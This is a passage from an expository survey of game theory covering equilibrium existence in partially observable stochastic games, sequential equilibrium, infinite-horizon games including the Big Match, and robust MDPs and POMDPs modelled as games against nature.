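For $\rho=\tfrac12$ and $H=20$, a window of 10 gives a bound of 6.25, which is of little use when the total reward cannot exceed 20. A window of 15 gives 0.2. The bound is much more useful for long games, since a window of 31 brings it below 0.01 when $H=1{,}000$.

Jordan and Kamgarpour also give a learning algorithm in which the players never communicate. Each player estimates a model of their own windows from experience and repeatedly shifts some probability towards the actions that look best. Each step approximately increases the potential function, which prevents the players from cycling. The time and data needed do not grow exponentially with the number of players. The guarantee assumes that every observation has at least some minimum probability in every state, and that the learners visit often enough the windows that matter for a best response.

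Filter stability is a demanding assumption, because a precise observation can drive two beliefs apart. For example, if two caregivers put the probability of hunger at 0.01 and 0.10 just before the baby cries, they put it at 0.07 and 0.47 just after. The condition therefore requires noisy observations and a state that changes enough. The two-table game violates it completely. The table never changes, so if player 1 sees it only at the start, any fixed window eventually excludes that observation.

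### Subgame-perfect and sequential equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would never carry out. Suppose player 1 can stay out, which gives the players 0 and 2, or enter. If player 1 enters, player 2 can fight, which gives both −1, or share, which gives both 1. "Stay out" and "fight if player 1 enters" form an equilibrium, because player 2 never has to fight. But if player 1 did enter, player 2 would do better to share.

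Reinhard Selten proposed *subgame perfection* in 1965 to rule out such equilibria. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, that is, from every node that the players can identify. Here the node after entry starts a subgame, and fighting is not an equilibrium there.

Now suppose there are two doors, and player 2 learns that player 1 entered but not through which one. The payoffs are the same as before. Player 2's information set contains one node for each door, so neither node starts a subgame. The whole game is the only subgame, so the equilibrium with the empty threat is subgame perfect. The same happens in most POSGs, because private observations usually leave some player unsure which node play has reached. But if everyone sees the state and all the actions, every stage starts a new subgame.

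David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced *sequential equilibrium* in 1982 for games with private information. It consists of a strategy profile and a belief for each private history, including those that the strategies never reach. The belief is a distribution over the nodes at which the player might be. Two conditions apply:

- At every private history, the player's strategy for the rest of the game is optimal, given the belief there and the other players' strategies.
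- The beliefs are *consistent*: they are the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for a sequence of strategy profiles that use every action with positive probability and converge to the equilibrium.

In the game with two doors, fighting is worse than sharing, no matter which door player 1 used. Fighting is therefore not optimal under any belief, so no sequential equilibrium includes the threat to fight.

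Every finite game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium. To prove this, we treat each private history as a separate player with the original player's rewards, and require each of these new players to give every action at least a small probability $\varepsilon$. With perfect recall, a path passes through a given history at most once, so each new player's payoff is linear in their own lottery. The fixed-point argument then gives an equilibrium. Every history that the rules allow has positive probability under this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule defines a belief at each one, and only the best actions there have probability above $\varepsilon$.

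As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, some sequence of the lotteries and beliefs converges, because they lie in closed and bounded sets. In the limit, every action played with positive probability is optimal at its history, given the belief there and later play. Backward induction from the last stage shows that the player also cannot gain by changing several lotteries at once.

The small probabilities fix the shortcut that failed in the existence proof. In the example there, a player who could earn 3 with RR kept playing LL and earned 1, because the self who moves after R never had to act. Once R has positive probability, that self chooses R to get 3 instead of 0, and the first self then prefers R too.

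Tang and colleagues prove that a sequential equilibrium exists even if the players use only mutually sufficient summaries, and that unilaterally sufficient summaries preserve every sequential equilibrium payoff. The second result fails for *weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which does not restrict beliefs at histories that the strategies never reach. In their counterexample, player 2 has a private type, −1 or +1, and can take 0.2 from player 1. Both players then choose −1, 0 or +1, and player 2 loses 1 if the choices match. Player 1 earns 1 by choosing 0 or player 2's type, and nothing otherwise.

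To deter player 2 from taking the 0.2, player 1 must choose each of the three numbers with a probability of at least 0.2. No single belief about player 2's type makes all three optimal. But suppose player 1 has also seen a private coin toss that has nothing to do with the game. After the unexpected theft, player 1 could believe that the type is −1 if the coin showed tails and +1 if it showed heads. It is then optimal to choose the believed type with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, so player 2, who does not see the coin, faces each number with probability 1/3. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows these beliefs, but sequential equilibrium does not, because the coin is independent of player 2's type and any limit of beliefs from Bayes' rule must be the same for heads and tails.

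## Games with infinitely many choices or stages

The proof for finite-horizon games relies on each player having finitely many plans, which requires finitely many actions, observations and stages. When any of these is infinite, compactness and continuity can sometimes replace finiteness. Games without an equilibrium usually lack compactness or continuity.

### Infinitely many actions

Two players each name a positive whole number. The player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, and a tie pays nothing. If player 1 commits to $m$, player 2 names $m+1$, so $\sup\inf u=-1$. By symmetry, $\inf\sup u=1$. Lotteries do not help, because for any lottery over whole numbers there is some $N$ that it exceeds with probability below 1%, and an opponent who names $N+1$ wins more than 99% of the time. This game therefore has no value, unlike the earlier game with payoff $1/n-1/m$, which has a value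 that neither player can attain.

In 1952 Irving Glicksberg proved that a one-shot game with finitely many players has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player's action set is compact and the payoffs are continuous functions of the actions. A set is compact if every sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member. A set of real numbers is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded.

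One way to prove it is to replace each action set with a finite grid. Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium of the grid game, and by continuity no action off the grid is much better than the nearest one on it. As the grid becomes finer, some subsequence of the equilibrium lotteries converges, because the set of lotteries over a compact set is also compact. The payoffs converge too, so in the limit no player can gain by deviating.

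The set of whole numbers is not compact, since the sequence $1, 2, 3, \dots$ has no convergent subsequence. If a largest choice $\infty$ is added to the game with payoff $1/n-1/m$, with $1/\infty=0$, the payoff is continuous and both players naming $\infty$ is an equilibrium.

Compact sets of choices do not guarantee an equilibrium if payoffs are discontinuous. A single player who picks $x$ between 0 and 1, and receives $x$ if $x<1$ and 0 if $x=1$, has no best choice. A two-player zero-sum game with discontinuous payoffs may not even have a value. In a 1957 example by Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe, player 1 picks $x$ and player 2 picks $y$, both between 0 and 1. Player 1 loses 1 if $x<y<x+\tfrac12$, gets 0 if $y=x$ or $y=x+\tfrac12$, and wins 1 otherwise.

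Player 1 can secure 1/3 by picking 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, but cannot do better. If $x$ is below ½ with probability $a$, player 1 gets at most $a$ when player 2 picks 1, and about $1-2a$ when player 2 picks a number just below ½. These cannot both exceed 1/3. Player 2 can hold the payoff to 3/7 by picking ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, but cannot hold it any lower. So $\sup\inf u=1/3$ and $\inf\sup u=3/7$, even with lotteries.

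In a game with several stages, discontinuities can arise even when every payoff is continuous. Suppose player 2 sees player 1's choice $x$ and prefers Left when $x<\tfrac12$ and Right when $x>\tfrac12$. Player 1's payoff can then jump at $x=\tfrac12$. Player 2 can break the tie there so that player 1 has a best choice, but when several players move at once, there may be no way to break ties that gives each of them a best choice. Christopher Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson gave an example in 1995 with compact action sets and continuous payoffs but no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Compactness and continuity also matter in robust decision problems where nature chooses from an infinite uncertainty set.

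### Infinitely many observations

Suppose each player has finitely many actions but first observes a number between 0 and 1. A strategy is then a function from those numbers to lotteries over actions, and continuity can fail in a new way.

Suppose both players see the same number $x$, drawn uniformly, and each then picks heads or tails. Let $s_k$ be the strategy "heads if the $k$th binary digit of $x$ is 1". Two players who both use $s_k$ always match. As $k$ grows, $s_k$ switches between heads and tails over ever shorter intervals of $x$, so it picks heads on about half of any fixed interval. Its natural limit is to toss a fair coin at every $x$. But two players who toss separate coins match only half the time, so the probability of a match drops from 1 to ½ in the limit.

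In 1985 Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber found a condition that excludes this. It requires that any set of observation combinations with probability zero when the players' observations are drawn independently, each from its own distribution, also has probability zero in the game. The condition fails when both players see the same number, because the combinations with $x_1=x_2$ have probability 0 under independence and 1 in the game. It holds if the observations are independent, if they have a joint density, or if each player has only countably many possible observations. With finitely many actions and bounded payoffs, the condition guarantees an equilibrium.

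This is because such a game can be rewritten as one with independent observations, in which a density multiplies the payoffs. One player's rapid switching then averages out against the other's, which restores continuity. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) uses this method for players with different prior probabilities. The original and rewritten games have the same equilibria, except on sets of observations with probability zero.

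Without the condition, a game may have no *measurable* equilibrium. In a three-player game that Robert Simon published in 2003, the state is a sequence of zeros and ones that is infinite in both directions. Each player has two actions and, after observing their own information, considers only finitely many states possible. The game has many equilibria, but none is measurable. A strategy that is not measurable switches between actions so irregularly that probabilities and expected payoffs are undefined, so nobody could evaluate it before play.

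A similar obstacle appears in a simpler puzzle. The puzzle is to assign heads or tails to every point on a circle so that each point $x$ differs from the point $x+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is an irrational fraction of a full turn. Repeated steps of $\alpha$ from any point give a chain that never returns to its start, so heads and tails can alternate along it. There are uncountably many chains, and choosing one of the two possible alternations for each chain solves the puzzle. However, no measurable assignment solves it. The set of heads must map to itself under a rotation by $2\alpha$, and a measurable set with this property has probability 0 or 1. A rotation by $\alpha$ swaps heads and tails, so the set of heads must also have probability ½. Simon's payoffs are more complicated than this, because otherwise the players could avoid the obstacle by tossing coins.

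Simon's example left open whether a measurable approximate equilibrium always exists. In 2014 Ziv Hellman showed that it does not, using a game with two players and two actions each in which no measurable strategies bring every type of every player within a small $\varepsilon$ of a best response. His result does not rule out measurable strategies under which a few types could gain a lot by deviating but each player's average gain would be small. *A Bayesian Game without epsilon equilibria* (2017) gives a three-player game in which even those do not exist. That game has non-measurable equilibria but no equilibrium payoff.

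In all three games, a player's own observation narrows the others' observations from a continuum to a finite list, which violates Milgrom and Weber's condition. A POSG with finite observation sets and a finite horizon always satisfies the condition.

### Infinitely many stages with discounting

An infinite-horizon game with finite sets of players, states, actions and observations and discount factor $\gamma<1$ has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

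Let no stage reward exceed $R$ in size. The rewards after stage $N$ then change a payoff by at most $R\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$, so the payoffs of two strategy profiles that agree for the first $N$ stages differ by at most

$$\varepsilon_N=\frac{2R\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. Stop the game after $N$ stages. The finite-horizon theorem gives an equilibrium of the shortened game. Extend it to the infinite game by letting everybody play some fixed action from then on, and call the result $\sigma^N$. A deviation from $\sigma^N$ gains nothing over the first $N$ stages and at most $\varepsilon_N$ afterwards.

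2. Number all the private histories of all the players. There are finitely many at each stage, so a single list $h_1,h_2,\dots$ contains them all. The lotteries that $\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\dots$ prescribe at $h_1$ lie in a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of the profiles has converging lotteries there. From this subsequence choose a further one that also converges at $h_2$, and so on. The sequence that takes its $k$th member from the $k$th subsequence converges at every history. Call its limit $\sigma^*$.

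3. Payoffs converge along this sequence. The expected reward of the first $T$ stages is a polynomial in finitely many action probabilities, so it converges, and the later stages matter less and less as $T$ grows. For every player $i$ and every deviation $\sigma_i'$, step 1 gives
$$u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}^N)\le u_i(\sigma^N)+\varepsilon_N.$$
In the limit, $u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}^*)\le u_i(\sigma^*)$, so nobody gains by deviating from $\sigma^*$.

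The proof uses perfect recall in step 1, through the finite-horizon theorem. The observations may be entirely private. For example, Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists with discounting when an adversary knows the true state and the agent sees only what the adversary reports.

He and Sun (2020) credit the infinite-horizon existence result for finitely many actions to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, whose 1983 paper assumes *continuity at infinity*, meaning that events in the distant future have little effect on payoffs. The standard case is discounted, bounded rewards. In the reprinted version, *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) also prove that the subgame-perfect equilibria of the infinite game are limits of approximate equilibria of shortened versions of the game, and that the same holds for sequential equilibria.

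A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why the word "approximate" is necessary. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If play has a known last stage, both players defect there and, by backward induction, at every earlier stage. With no last stage and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, "cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever" is an equilibrium, because a defector gains 1 once and loses 1 at every later stage, for a discounted loss of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If the players use the same strategies in a game of $N$ stages, each can gain only $0.9^{N-1}$ by defecting at the end, which tends to 0 as $N$ grows. Cooperation is thus a limit of approximate equilibria of the finite games, but not of exact ones.

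For the infinite game, the proof gives one lottery for each of infinitely many private histories, and this list may have no finite description. In a stochastic game where every player sees the state, one lottery per player and state is enough, but private observations may not allow such a summary. Stopping at a finite stage gives an approximate equilibrium. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an equilibrium of the first 100 stages is within 0.0006 of an equilibrium of the whole game, although 100 stages already have far too many histories to list.

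### Long-run averages and the Big Match

If players care about the long-run average reward per stage, the rewards in any finite number of stages don't affect the payoff, so continuity at infinity fails. Even a one-player problem may then have no optimal strategy. In one example, the player can stop at any stage $t$ for a final payoff of $1-1/t$, or continue. Stopping later always gives a higher payoff, but the strategies "stop at stage $t$" converge to "never stop", whose payoff is 0.

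An MDP with finitely many states and actions is better behaved. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that some stationary strategy without randomness is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and this strategy is also optimal for the long-run average. With two opposing players, the corresponding statement is false, as a game that Dean Gillette introduced in 1957 shows. In the *Big Match*, player 1 chooses between Stop and Continue while player 2 chooses Left or Right:

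| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| Continue | 0 | 1 |

The players see every action. Once player 1 stops, the payoff never changes, so in effect player 1 has one chance to bet that player 2 is about to play Left. In *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman describe the same game as hiding one or two pebbles in a hand.

When payoffs are discounted and multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to make them averages, the value is ½ for every $\gamma$. Player 2 tosses a fair coin at each stage. Player 1 stops with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ at each stage, which is about 0.0099 for $\gamma=0.99$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this probability approaches 0. The limiting strategy is never to stop, which earns nothing if player 2 always plays Left.

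No other stationary strategy works for the long-run average either. If player 1 stops with the same positive probability at every stage, player 2 always plays Right, and play ends up at 0 forever. Player 1 must therefore react to what player 2 has done. Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a way in 1968, which *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* presents as follows. Let $m$ be the number of times player 2 has played Right minus the number of times player 2 has played Left, and fix a whole number $M$. At each stage, player 1 stops with probability

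$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

If player 2 has mostly played Right, player 1 has been earning well and is unlikely to risk stopping. If player 2 has mostly played Left, player 1 has been earning little and stopping has become more promising, so player 1 stops with higher probability.

With $M=9$, a player 2 who always plays Left faces a certain stop by the tenth stage, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 forever. Against a player 2 who always plays Right, the probability that player 1 ever stops is

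$$1-\prod_{k=10}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac1{k^2}\Big)=\frac1{10},$$

so the average payoff is 0.9. A coin-tossing player 2 holds it to ½. Blackwell and Ferguson proved that the strategy guarantees at least $M/(2M+2)$ in the long run against everything, which is 0.45 for $M=9$ and approaches ½ as $M$ grows. The Big Match therefore has a value of ½.

Player 1 cannot guarantee ½ exactly. Suppose some strategy did, and consider the first stage at which it stops with positive probability $p$ after some sequence of player 2's actions. Player 2 can play that sequence, then Right, and toss a fair coin at every later stage.

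The long-run average is then $(1-p)/2$, which is less than ½. To be optimal, the strategy must therefore never stop, but then player 2 can always play Left, which makes the average 0. So the game has a value and player 2 has an optimal strategy, but player 1 has no optimal strategy, only strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal.

Near-optimal play also requires memory. Hansen and colleagues note that a strategy for player 1 is worthless if it depends only on the stage number or only on a finite memory. They prove that the stage number and a memory with just two states are enough together. The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy must store $m$, so its number of memory states grows in proportion to the number of stages. According to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025), later strategies reduced this to a power of $\log n$ after $n$ stages, but they relied on hiding the memory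 from player 2. The paper constructs strategies that don't need to hide it.

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a *uniform value* if the players see the state. This is a number $v$ such that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, each player has a single strategy that secures $v$ up to $\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently long game, so the players do not need to know how long the game will last.

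Whether the Big Match has a value depends on how one averages the payoffs over stages. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, considers rules that assign a weight to every set of stages and keep that weight the same when every stage in the set moves one step later. The ordinary long-run average can be extended to such a rule, but other rules put all the weight on blocks of stages that grow longer and lie ever further apart. Neyman constructs a rule under which player 1 cannot guarantee any positive payoff and player 2 cannot hold the payoff below ½, so the game has no value under that rule.

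Blocks can hurt player 1 when player 1 uses the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy. Player 2 plays Right between the blocks, which makes $m$ very large, and Left inside them. Player 1 then hardly ever stops during a block and earns 0 at nearly all the stages that count. In a finite MDP, by contrast, Neyman shows that Blackwell's stationary strategies are optimal under every such rule.

### When both players see the same signals

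Many papers prove that "partially observable" zero-sum games have a value and optimal strategies, even with infinitely many states or stages. In most of these papers the state is hidden from both players, but neither player has private information.

Bhabak and Saha (2022), in *Partially Observable Discrete-time Discounted Markov Games with General Utility*, split the state into a part that both players see and a part that neither sees. Both players base their choices on a history that contains the visible part and both players' actions. The players also share one record of signals and actions in Saha's *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Partial Information and Average Payoff* (2014) and in Wen, Xia and Yu's *Finite-Horizon Partially Observable Semi-Markov Games with Risk Probability Criteria* (2025). In the latter, the time between decisions is random. Wen and colleagues trace this line of work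 to a 2004 paper by Ghosh and others.

Information is then symmetric, so the game is equivalent to a stochastic game whose state is the players' shared belief $b$. With discounting, its value satisfies Shapley's equation

$$V(b)=\operatorname{val}\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V(b^{a,o})\Big]_{a},$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the belief after joint action $a$ and signal $o$. There are infinitely many beliefs, but the argument for Shapley's original game still works, so the equation has exactly one bounded solution. Each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on $b$.

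Sometimes the players need a belief about more than the hidden state. In Bhabak and Saha's game, the players maximise or minimise the expected utility of the total reward. The utility function need not be linear, so it matters how much player 1 has earned so far. The players cannot see this amount because rewards depend on the hidden part of the state, so they keep a joint belief about the hidden state and the running total. In Wen and colleagues' game, player 1 wants to minimise the probability of falling short of a target, so the joint belief covers the hidden state and the amount still needed to reach the target.

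None of these theorems covers the two-table game in which only player 1 knows the table, because the players in that game have no shared belief. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2017), in *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions*, study games with private observations, where each agent has its own hidden state and sees only a noisy signal of it. The agents affect one another through the distribution of all their states. They call it "all but impossible" to show that even approximate equilibria exist when there are few agents.

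This does not conflict with the discounted proof above, which requires finite sets. Saldi and colleagues allow a continuum of states, actions and observations, and avoid the difficulty by letting the number of agents go to infinity. One agent then has no effect on the population, so each agent faces a POMDP in which the population's distribution changes in a fixed way over time. In equilibrium, each agent's strategy is optimal given these changes, and the changes result from all agents using that strategy. Such an equilibrium exists if costs are bounded and continuous, the action set is compact, and the transition and observation probabilities vary continuously. If a large enough finite number of agents use this strategy, none can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

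### Hidden states and very patient players

When players share their signals, the discounted game has a value for every $\gamma$, but the value may not converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It does converge if the players see the state, and Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the value is then a power series in a root of $1-\gamma$ near $\gamma=1$. Their proof uses finitely many polynomial inequalities to describe the optimal strategies, which is impossible if the states are infinitely many beliefs.

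Mertens conjectured that the values converge anyway. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, refuted this with a seven-state game in which the players take turns, see each other's actions and payoffs, and receive the same signals. Play alternates between phases that pay player 1 one unit per stage and phases that pay nothing. Player 2 controls the paying phases, player 1 controls the others, and each wants to leave the phases they control.

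The player in control can wait or quit. After each wait, both players see a good or a bad signal with equal probability, and a bad signal returns the player to the start. If player 1 quits after $n$ good signals in a row, the attempt fails with probability $2^{-n}$, and play then stays at payoff 0 forever. If player 2's attempt fails, play stays at payoff 1 forever, but player 2's failure probability falls only with every second good signal. Player 1 can therefore choose among the failure probabilities 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and player 2 only among 1, ¼, 1/16 and so on.

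Write $\lambda=1-\gamma$. Reducing the risk to $r$ takes about $2/r$ stages, which costs about $2\lambda/r$ of the remaining discounted total. The sum of the risk and the waiting cost,

$$r+\frac{2\lambda}{r},$$

is smallest at $r=\sqrt{2\lambda}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{2\lambda}$. At half or twice that risk it is $\tfrac52\sqrt{2\lambda}$. For small $\lambda$, the value at the start of a paying phase is approximately player 2's cost divided by the sum of both players' costs.

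If $\lambda$ is 1/32, 1/512 and so on, then $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ is ¼, 1/16 and so on, which both players can choose. Their costs are equal, and the value tends to ½. If $\lambda$ is 1/128, 1/2048 and so on, then $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ is ⅛, 1/32 and so on, which only player 1 can choose. Player 2 has to take half or twice the ideal risk, and the value tends to

$$\frac{5/2}{2+5/2}=\frac59.$$

As the players become more patient, the value therefore keeps moving between ½ and 5/9, and the game has no uniform value. Ziliotto also builds a similar game in which the values of the $n$-stage games do not converge, one in which the players receive no signals about the state, and one in which the players see the state but the action sets are infinite.

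Ziliotto's players can get stuck forever, so early events always matter. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the uniform value exists if the influence of the past fades in a suitable sense. In its *hidden stochastic games*, both players also see all actions and signals. The condition, adapted from one that Wolfgang Doeblin introduced for Markov chains, requires that for every way of playing there is some fixed belief such that, whatever the initial belief, the players' belief has a positive probability of being close to the fixed one after enough stages. The two-table game with uninformative signals fails the condition because the table never changes and the initial belief lasts forever.

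Chatterjee and colleagues replace the infinitely many beliefs with a finite grid, which gives an ordinary stochastic game with a uniform value. They divide play into long blocks. In the first part of each block, the beliefs in the original game and the grid game become close, and in the much longer second part the average payoffs nearly agree. As the grid becomes finer, the values of the grid games converge to the uniform value of the original game. The condition holds, for example, if every combination of state and signal can occur after enough stages, whatever the players do. A weaker condition, under which the influence of the initial belief fades over time, guarantees a uniform value only when there are no signals.

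The grid gives an algorithm that approximates the uniform value to any accuracy, but Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute it exactly for all games that satisfy the condition. Without the condition, no algorithm can approximate the long-run value of every game, even with only one player. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 2003 for POMDPs in which the player receives no informative signals. Such a player can only commit to a sequence of actions. In the proof, the sequence has to spell out the steps of a computation, and the game randomly checks a few details that the player cannot predict. If the computation halts, some sequence passes with probability close to 1, and otherwise every sequence almost certainly fails. An algorithm that approximated the value could therefore decide whether any given computation halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible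 in 1936.

The long-run value of a POMDP always exists, and Chatterjee and colleagues cite a 2022 result that finite-memory strategies come arbitrarily close to it. But no algorithm can calculate in advance how much memory is enough. If one could, checking the controllers of that size would approximate the value, which no algorithm can do in general.

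## Robust decision problems as games against nature

A caregiver who has watched a baby for only a few days can't know that a sated baby becomes hungry with probability exactly 0.1, and might know only that the probability lies between 0.05 and 0.6. A cautious caregiver can choose the strategy whose worst result over that range is best. This turns a problem with one decision maker into a zero-sum game in which an imagined opponent, *nature*, picks the probability that does the most harm. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (Grand-Clément and Vieille, 2025) traces this approach back to Abraham Wald.

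### Robust MDPs and rectangular sets

A *robust MDP* has the states, actions and rewards of an MDP, but its transition probabilities depend on parameters $u$ that the agent doesn't know. The *uncertainty set* $\mathcal U$ contains the values that $u$ may take, and each $u$ in it gives a full list of transition probabilities $P_u(s'\mid s,a)$. Let $\sigma$ be the agent's strategy and $\theta$ nature's, a rule for choosing $u$. The *robust value* over $H$ stages is

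$$V=\sup_\sigma\,\inf_\theta\;\mathbb E_{\sigma,\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Suppose the caregiver sees that the baby is sated and two stages remain. Feeding costs 5, while ignoring the baby costs $10p$ on average, where $p$ is the unknown probability of hunger. In the worst case, ignoring costs 6 on average, so the robust caregiver feeds the baby. A caregiver who knew that $p=0.1$ would ignore the baby.

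Suppose that a sated baby can also become hungry while the caregiver sings. If the probabilities of hunger after singing and after ignoring can take any two values in the range, nature can choose them separately. An uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ is *(s,a)-rectangular* if nature can choose separately for every state-action pair, so that $\mathcal U$ is a product of sets, one per pair. If singing makes no difference to hunger, the two probabilities are equal and the set is only *s-rectangular*. Nature's choices for different states are then independent, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. In an *a-rectangular* set, choices for different actions are independent, but choices for different states under the same action may be linked.

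If the set is (s,a)-rectangular and nature can choose afresh at each stage, the agent can solve the problem backwards:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\inf_{u\in\mathcal U}\sum_{s'}P_u(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}(s')\Big].$$

Separate minimisation works because nature's choice for one pair doesn't limit its choice for another. If its choices are linked across states, separate minimisation can be too pessimistic. Suppose a traveller must cross two bridges, which hold with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ for some fixed $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9. Taking the worst case at each bridge separately gives a success probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the smallest possible value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.09.

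### Static and dynamic uncertainty when the agent sees the state

Under *static* uncertainty, nature picks $u$ once and keeps it, while under *dynamic* uncertainty it may pick a new $u$ at every stage. According to Bovy and colleagues, Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that the two give the same value in (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs with either a finite horizon or discounting.

In such a problem, nature gains nothing from being allowed to change the probabilities between visits to a state. The agent has an optimal memoryless strategy, which chooses an action from the current state alone. Against this strategy, the rest of play from a given state does not depend on how the agent got there, so the same probabilities are worst for the agent at every visit.

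With a finite horizon, "state" has to include the stage. Suppose a shop earns 1 per stage and closes for refurbishment after any stage with unknown probability $p$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A shop that closes earns 0 for one stage and 5 in every later stage. Over three stages, a dynamic nature keeps the shop open after stage 1 and closes it after stage 2, for a total of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A static nature has to use the same $p$ both times, so the expected total is

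$$1+5p+(1-p)(2-p)=3+2p+p^2,$$

which is at least 3. The two values differ even though the owner sees everything and has no decisions to make. The difference disappears if each stage has its own copy of the states, a way of describing finite-horizon problems that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out. The two closing probabilities are then separate parameters, and a static nature can also hold the total to 2. With discounting and no last stage, the future looks the same at every visit and no copies are necessary.

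Even if the values are equal, a static opponent can be much easier to play against. In the Big Match, no strategy with finite memory does well for player 1 in the long run against an unrestricted player 2. Now suppose player 2 must play Left with the same probability $y$ at every stage. Grand-Clément and Vieille point out that player 1 can then toss a coin at the first stage to choose between stopping at once, which earns $y$ on average, and never stopping, which earns $1-y$. The average is ½ for every $y$ and every discount factor. They also show that a static opponent isn't always this much easier, since in some games player 1 must still react to what player 2 has done.

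Their paper matches each kind of rectangularity to a kind of stochastic game. An s-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to Shapley's game with simultaneous moves, and an (s,a)-rectangular one corresponds to a game in which nature sees the agent's action before moving. Without rectangularity, a robust MDP has no counterpart among ordinary stochastic games.

### Robust POMDPs

In a *robust POMDP*, the agent doesn't see the state either. It can't compute a single belief with Bayes' rule, as it would in an ordinary POMDP, because the rule needs the transition probabilities. Suppose the caregiver knows that the baby is sated, ignores it and then hears it cry. With the cry probabilities used before (0.8 for a hungry baby and 0.1 for a sated one), the probability of hunger is 0.30 if $p=0.05$ and 0.92 if $p=0.6$, so a caregiver who doesn't know $p$ has a range of beliefs instead of one.

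In Bovy and colleagues' definition, each state produces a private observation for the agent, another for nature and a public one for both, so nature may also be uncertain about the state. Nature remembers its own choices and sees the agent's past actions, while the agent never sees nature's choices. Uncertain observation probabilities need no separate treatment, because one can store the observation in the state, as in ordinary POSGs. The robust value is again a sup inf, and each player's strategy depends on that player's private history.

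Two further components complete the definition: *stickiness*, the rule for when nature's choices become fixed, and the *order of play*, which settles whether nature chooses before or after seeing the agent's current action. Bovy and colleagues illustrate stickiness with a drone that delivers packages:

- A dented blade makes the drone drift with some unknown probability. The dent doesn't change, so nature picks the probability once. This is *full stickiness*, or static uncertainty.
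- Wind also pushes the drone off course, but the wind changes. Nature can pick a new probability at every stage, which is *zero stickiness*, or dynamic uncertainty.
- A town installs monitors to catch drones in its no-fly zones. It tries out several placements before settling on one, so the probability of detection can vary at first and is fixed later. This is *partial stickiness*.

Stickiness is a function that takes a parameter, nature's current observations and the agent's action, and returns 1 if the parameter's value becomes fixed. Under *observation-based* stickiness, a parameter becomes fixed once it might have affected a transition, given the current observations and action. Suppose $p$ governs transitions out of state 1 and $q$ governs transitions out of state 2. If the two states produce different observations, $q$ stays free until play reaches state 2. If they produce the same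 observations, both parameters become fixed at the first transition.

Letting nature change its choice over time or see the agent's action cannot improve the value the agent can guarantee. A dynamic nature can always repeat its first choice, and a nature that sees the action can ignore it. Any guarantee a strategy has against a dynamic nature that sees the action therefore also holds against a static nature that doesn't.

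### Building the POSG

Given a stickiness rule and an order of play, Bovy and colleagues turn the robust POMDP into a zero-sum POSG with alternating moves. They store in the state everything that limits nature's later choices. Let $f$ be the list of parameters fixed so far, with their values. If the agent moves first, play goes as follows.

1. The game is in an *agent state* $(s,f)$. At the start, $f$ is empty.
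2. The agent picks an action $a$ and receives $R(s,a)$. The game moves with certainty to the *nature state* $(s,f,a)$, where nature observes $a$.
3. Nature picks any $u$ in $\mathcal U$ that agrees with $f$.
4. Chance draws the next state $s'$ from $P_u(\cdot\mid s,a)$.
5. The list is updated to $f'$, and the game moves to the agent state $(s',f')$.

The update rule gives each parameter $v$ the value

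$$f'(v)=\begin{cases}u(v) & \text{if } v \text{ sticks at this move},\\ f(v) & \text{otherwise},\end{cases}$$

where $f(v)$ is blank if $v$ was still free. If nature picks a drift probability of 0.2 for the dented blade, every later state contains the entry "drift = 0.2", and nature can never pick anything else. If the cause is wind, the entry stays blank.

In both $(s,f)$ and $(s,f,a)$, the agent receives its observation of $s$. It never sees $f$, because the robust POMDP keeps nature's choice hidden.

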